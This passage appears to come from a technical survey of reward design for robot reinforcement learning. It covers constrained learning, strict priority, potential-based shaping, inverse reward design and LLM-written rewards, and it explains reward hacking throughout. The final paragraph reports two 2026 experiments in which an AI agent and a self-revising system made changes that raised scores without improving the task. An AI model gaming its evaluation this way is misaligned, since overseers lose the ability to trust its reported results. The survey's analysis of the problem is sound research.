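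A robot with 100 points still to earn loses 25 of them on average when it badly breaks a soft limit, so a violation that gains 30 points is worthwhile. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* therefore treats some remaining violations of soft limits as an expected property of the method. It also notes that $\delta$ depends only on the worst violation. A robot already losing the maximum for a torque violation can also exceed its speed limit without losing more.

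*SoloParkour* (2024) builds on this method, which requires positive rewards, so it adds a survival bonus of 0.5 points per step and clips negative totals to zero. These changes can bring back the incentive to stand still.

Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 individual limits on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, and tested it on real stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. External cameras tracked its position so that the controller could receive a map of the terrain. Each version made 40 attempts at each obstacle:

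| Version | Obstacles crossed | Stairs crossed sideways | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded velocity as a reward | 79.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Commanded velocity as another limit | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| As a reward, with style limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 40.0% | 3.7% |

In the first version, the robot often would not walk sideways over the stairs. The commanded velocity was then made a limit too, so that standing still counted as a violation. With this change, the robot crossed twice as often but exceeded the torque limit more. Replacing weights with limits did not remove the trade-off between progress and safety.

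The last row shows the effect an unsuitable limit can have. One style limit keeps the robot's body level, which is reasonable on flat ground but incompatible with climbing a high platform. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore switched off the style limits on rough terrain in the other two versions.

Strict limits can also prevent learning. When every limit had $p_i = 1$, the robot earned no reward in training, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. This is the same bootstrap problem that occurs when success is rare.

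### Limits on humanoids and a robot with no reward

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the Lagrangian method to BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall. They kept twelve reward terms and replaced three others, for joint torque, joint velocity and tracking a reference motion, with two limits, one on motor energy and one on asymmetry between the left and right legs. When they tried more limits, as in the four-legged work, training had difficulty converging. They suspect that far fewer gaits satisfy many limits at once for humanoids than for four-legged robots.

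Huang and colleagues also tried nine fixed energy weights from 0.001 to 0.1 in an ordinary weighted sum. The low weights didn't save energy, and the high ones made the robot fall. The Lagrangian method reached the energy limit in simulation and kept the robot walking. On the real robot, they report about 2.3 times lower energy use than with the ordinary sum.

This result is puzzling at first, because once the multiplier settles, it is just another fixed weight. The timing may explain it. The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot can learn to walk before energy counts for much. Knox and colleagues suggested the same approach for collision penalties. The two methods also discounted energy differently, so their weights aren't directly comparable. Huang and colleagues still had to tune the energy limit itself, and each search took about four hours.

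*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) drops the reward entirely. Its robot has six telescopic legs with wheels and has to stand up from an arbitrary pose. Five kinds of limit define the task: final pose, falling, body contact, leg speed and final tilt. Each limit is weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training. The weight on tilt rose until the robot had learned to finish level, then fell so that the harder limits could dominate.

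Ishihara and colleagues' real robot stood up from all 19 poses they tested. Five hand-written rewards had failed on the same task in simulation, though they don't claim that every reward would fail. Two other constrained methods, including the termination method of Chane-Sane and colleagues, also failed to learn it. Limits alone can't express a goal such as walking as fast as possible, and once a robot meets them all, the score doesn't favour one acceptable behaviour over another.

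Other recent designs enforce some requirements as constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) rewards a two-legged robot for following commands and treats its safety requirements as constraints. *HWC-Loco* (2025) learns a humanoid's constraints from recordings of human motion, which removes the need for hand-written pose penalties. But *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) still describes constrained training on humanoid hardware as an open challenge.

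### Quantities without a limit

Limits mainly correct wrong weights between terms. They don't correct a wrong measurement or supply a missing term. Suppose the designer of the room-driving robot replaces the collision penalty with a limit of two collisions per trial. This rules out the robot that drives at full speed and hits everything. But the robot that tips over after three seconds has only one collision, and it scores 6.8 while the good driver scores 6.0. The designer still has to correct how the score averages speed.

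Ishihara and colleagues' tests show a similar effect. With limits only on pose and falling, the fastest leg joint reached 3.0 radians per second. Adding a limit on body contact reduced contact from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the peak speed rose to 8.9. A limit on leg speed brought the peak speed down to 1.1, but contact rose to 1.0%. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so some of these changes could be chance. Still, swinging the legs fast would be one way to keep the body off the floor when nothing limits leg speed.

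Limits can also fail to protect the primary term when the auxiliary terms are easier for the learner. In Li and colleagues' experiments with language models, a constrained method collapsed too.

In most of this work, the robot breaks its limits freely in simulation while it learns, which a robot learning in the real world can't do safely. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) shifts the reward weights as the robot approaches a limit, instead of waiting for a violation, and notes that no constrained method yet guarantees near-zero violations during learning.

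### Strict priority

With strict priority, the designer ranks the terms. The search maximises the first term and uses the second only to choose among controllers that tie for best on the first. Researchers call this ordering lexicographic, after the way a dictionary sorts words. The order is fixed, unlike in lexicase selection.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formal version with some slack. Starting from the set $\Pi_0$ of all controllers, each term $J_i$ narrows the set:

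$$\Pi_{i+1} = \Bigl\{\pi \in \Pi_i : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_i} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\Bigr\}$$

The slack $\epsilon_i$ is how much of term $i$ a controller may give up to improve later terms. No gain in energy efficiency can offset a larger loss. A gate is looser, because a controller can still trade a little of the primary term for a larger auxiliary reward.

When care is ranked first, strict priority without slack selects the robot that stands still from the three driving behaviours. With a slack of 6 points, the moderate driver also passes the comparison on care and is then selected because it is faster. The slack therefore controls how much care can be traded for speed, much as a weight does, but the designer states it in units of the first term.

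Ranking terms in strict order works poorly when the first term is noisy. Suppose two delivery robots both arrive in 90% of trials, and one uses half as much energy. A designer who ranks arrival first and energy second would want the efficient robot. But if the designer tests each robot in 100 trials, the two will have the same number of arrivals only about 9% of the time. Otherwise the robot that happened to arrive more often wins, so the efficient one is chosen only about 55% of the time.

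A slack of 5 percentage points raises that to about 90%. But more than half the time, an efficient robot whose true arrival rate is 85% would then beat one whose true rate is 90%. More trials would reduce both errors but take time.

Strict priority is also hard to use in reinforcement learning. Most algorithms estimate the value of each state with the Bellman equation, which computes it from the values of the states that follow. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this equation doesn't apply to lexicographic (strict-priority) tasks, so the few earlier methods that tackled such tasks directly were heuristics without guarantees, and some never reached the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they tested on benchmark problems.

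The ranking also makes an error in the first term more harmful. In a weighted sum, an energy penalty might make spinning on the spot score poorly. If wheel speed is ranked first with no slack, no later term can do this.

### Shaping that cancels out

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles.

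Suppose the goal is 100 metres away, and the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer but loses none for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points. Each circle that takes the bicycle 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back earns 40 points, so ten circles earn 400. The crowd-navigation robot's points for getting closer had the same loophole.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that closes this loophole completely. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the added reward is

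$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along any path of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs, and the sum collapses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting, each circle now earns 40 points and loses 40. With discounting, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero over time, so every path from the same starting point eventually earns the same total added reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Adding the same amount to every controller's return can't change which one is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward keeps this guarantee in every environment.

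Individual shaping rewards can still look wrong. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bicycle that never moves from a spot 100 metres from the goal earns 1 point per step, which a designer might mistake for a loophole. Those points have a discounted total of 100, the same as a bicycle earns from the shaping by riding from that spot to the goal. The bicycle that arrives still scores higher because it also gets the reward for reaching the goal.

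The guarantee holds only if the potential has the same value, usually zero, wherever an episode can end. Otherwise, if a time limit stops the episode while the bicycle is 1 metre from the goal, the controller keeps 99 of the 100 shaping points without arriving.

The cancellation also means that shaping can't change which controller is best, so it can't add requirements such as saving energy or avoiding bumps. In Doncieux's terms, it can only be a process helper, not a goal refiner. It also preserves any fault in the original reward.

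This kind of shaping doesn't help an evolutionary search that uses only the total for each trial. If every trial starts from the same place and the designer follows the rule about endings, shaping adds the same number to every controller's total, which gives selection no new information. A method that learns from each step can benefit, because it receives the reward for a good move immediately. Even then, the theorem concerns the best controller, and training may stop at a different one.

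### Treating the written reward as evidence

All the designs so far take the designer's formula literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats it as a clue. The designer wrote a proxy reward while thinking of a particular training environment, and the robot tries to infer the true reward behind it. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights the designer wrote and $w^*$ for the true ones, Bayes' rule gives

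$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*)\,P(w^*)$$

The method assumes that designers are likely to write a proxy reward that produces good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the training environment. If two candidate sets of true weights favour the same behaviour there, they explain the proxy equally well, so the robot should remain unsure which is correct.

For example, a designer trains a delivery robot in a dry building and subtracts a point for each metre travelled. The score has no extra penalty for wet floors. In a new building, the shortest route crosses a metre of wet floor, and a detour adds 4 metres. A robot that takes the score literally crosses the wet floor. But the training building had no wet floors, so the designer would have written the same score whatever the right penalty was. Suppose the robot considers extra penalties of 0, 2 and 10 points equally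 plausible. A planner that assumes the worst takes the detour, while one that uses the average of 4 is indifferent between the routes. The inference therefore protects the robot only if its planner also avoids risk.

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that reward hacking became less of a problem in the original experiments. With this approach, though, the robot can be uncertain only about quantities in its list of possible terms, so it needs a way to represent wet floors before it can be cautious about them. It may also avoid harmless or useful things just because they are new.

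The assumption about designers is also questionable, because more than half of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study failed to encode the task they were written for. If a reward already produces bad behaviour in training, the method's inferences from it are wrong.

Two follow-ups collect more evidence from the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions for the designer that narrow down the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and infers one true reward from all of them. This suits designers like Booth and colleagues' participants, whose rewards often worked in an easy layout but not in every layout. But the method treats the separate rewards as independent evidence, so a designer who makes the same mistake in every environment would make the robot more confident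 in a wrong reward.

### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 proposes rewards as program code, the system trains a controller on each, and GPT-4 revises the code based on the training results. Eureka's rewards matched or exceeded human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated robot tasks, and on 15 of 20 in another set, which tested dexterous hands. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they still matched human-written rewards on most tasks in the first set.

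Most of the machine-written rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but led to better performance. *Eureka* interprets this as the discovery of new design principles. A weak correlation could also mean that a reward works through a shortcut, or that it suits the particular learning algorithm, as many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study did. Success rates can't distinguish these explanations, so someone has to watch the resulting behaviour.

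Whether automated search for reward functions reduces unintended behaviour depends mainly on the measure used to judge the finished controllers. *Eureka* keeps the rewards whose controllers do best on a separate measure of task success. The search can test many more candidates than a person would, and it discards rewards that encourage standing still or riding in circles, provided the measure is sound. If the measure is flawed, the search selects rewards whose controllers exploit the flaw.

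Suppose one candidate reward in 50 produces a controller that gets a perfect score on the success measure without doing the task. A person who tries five rewards has about a 10% chance of including one of these, while a search that tries 80 has about an 80% chance. If the search does include one, it will pick it because nothing scores higher. The person is also more likely to notice the problem, because they watch a robot after each attempt.

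Two experiments from 2026, one with the AI agent that tuned a four-legged robot's training and one with Wahi's system that revised its own instructions, each included a change that raised the score without improving performance on the task. In each case, a separate measure revealed this. Neither experiment compared how often automated search and human designers produced behaviour that people would reject.
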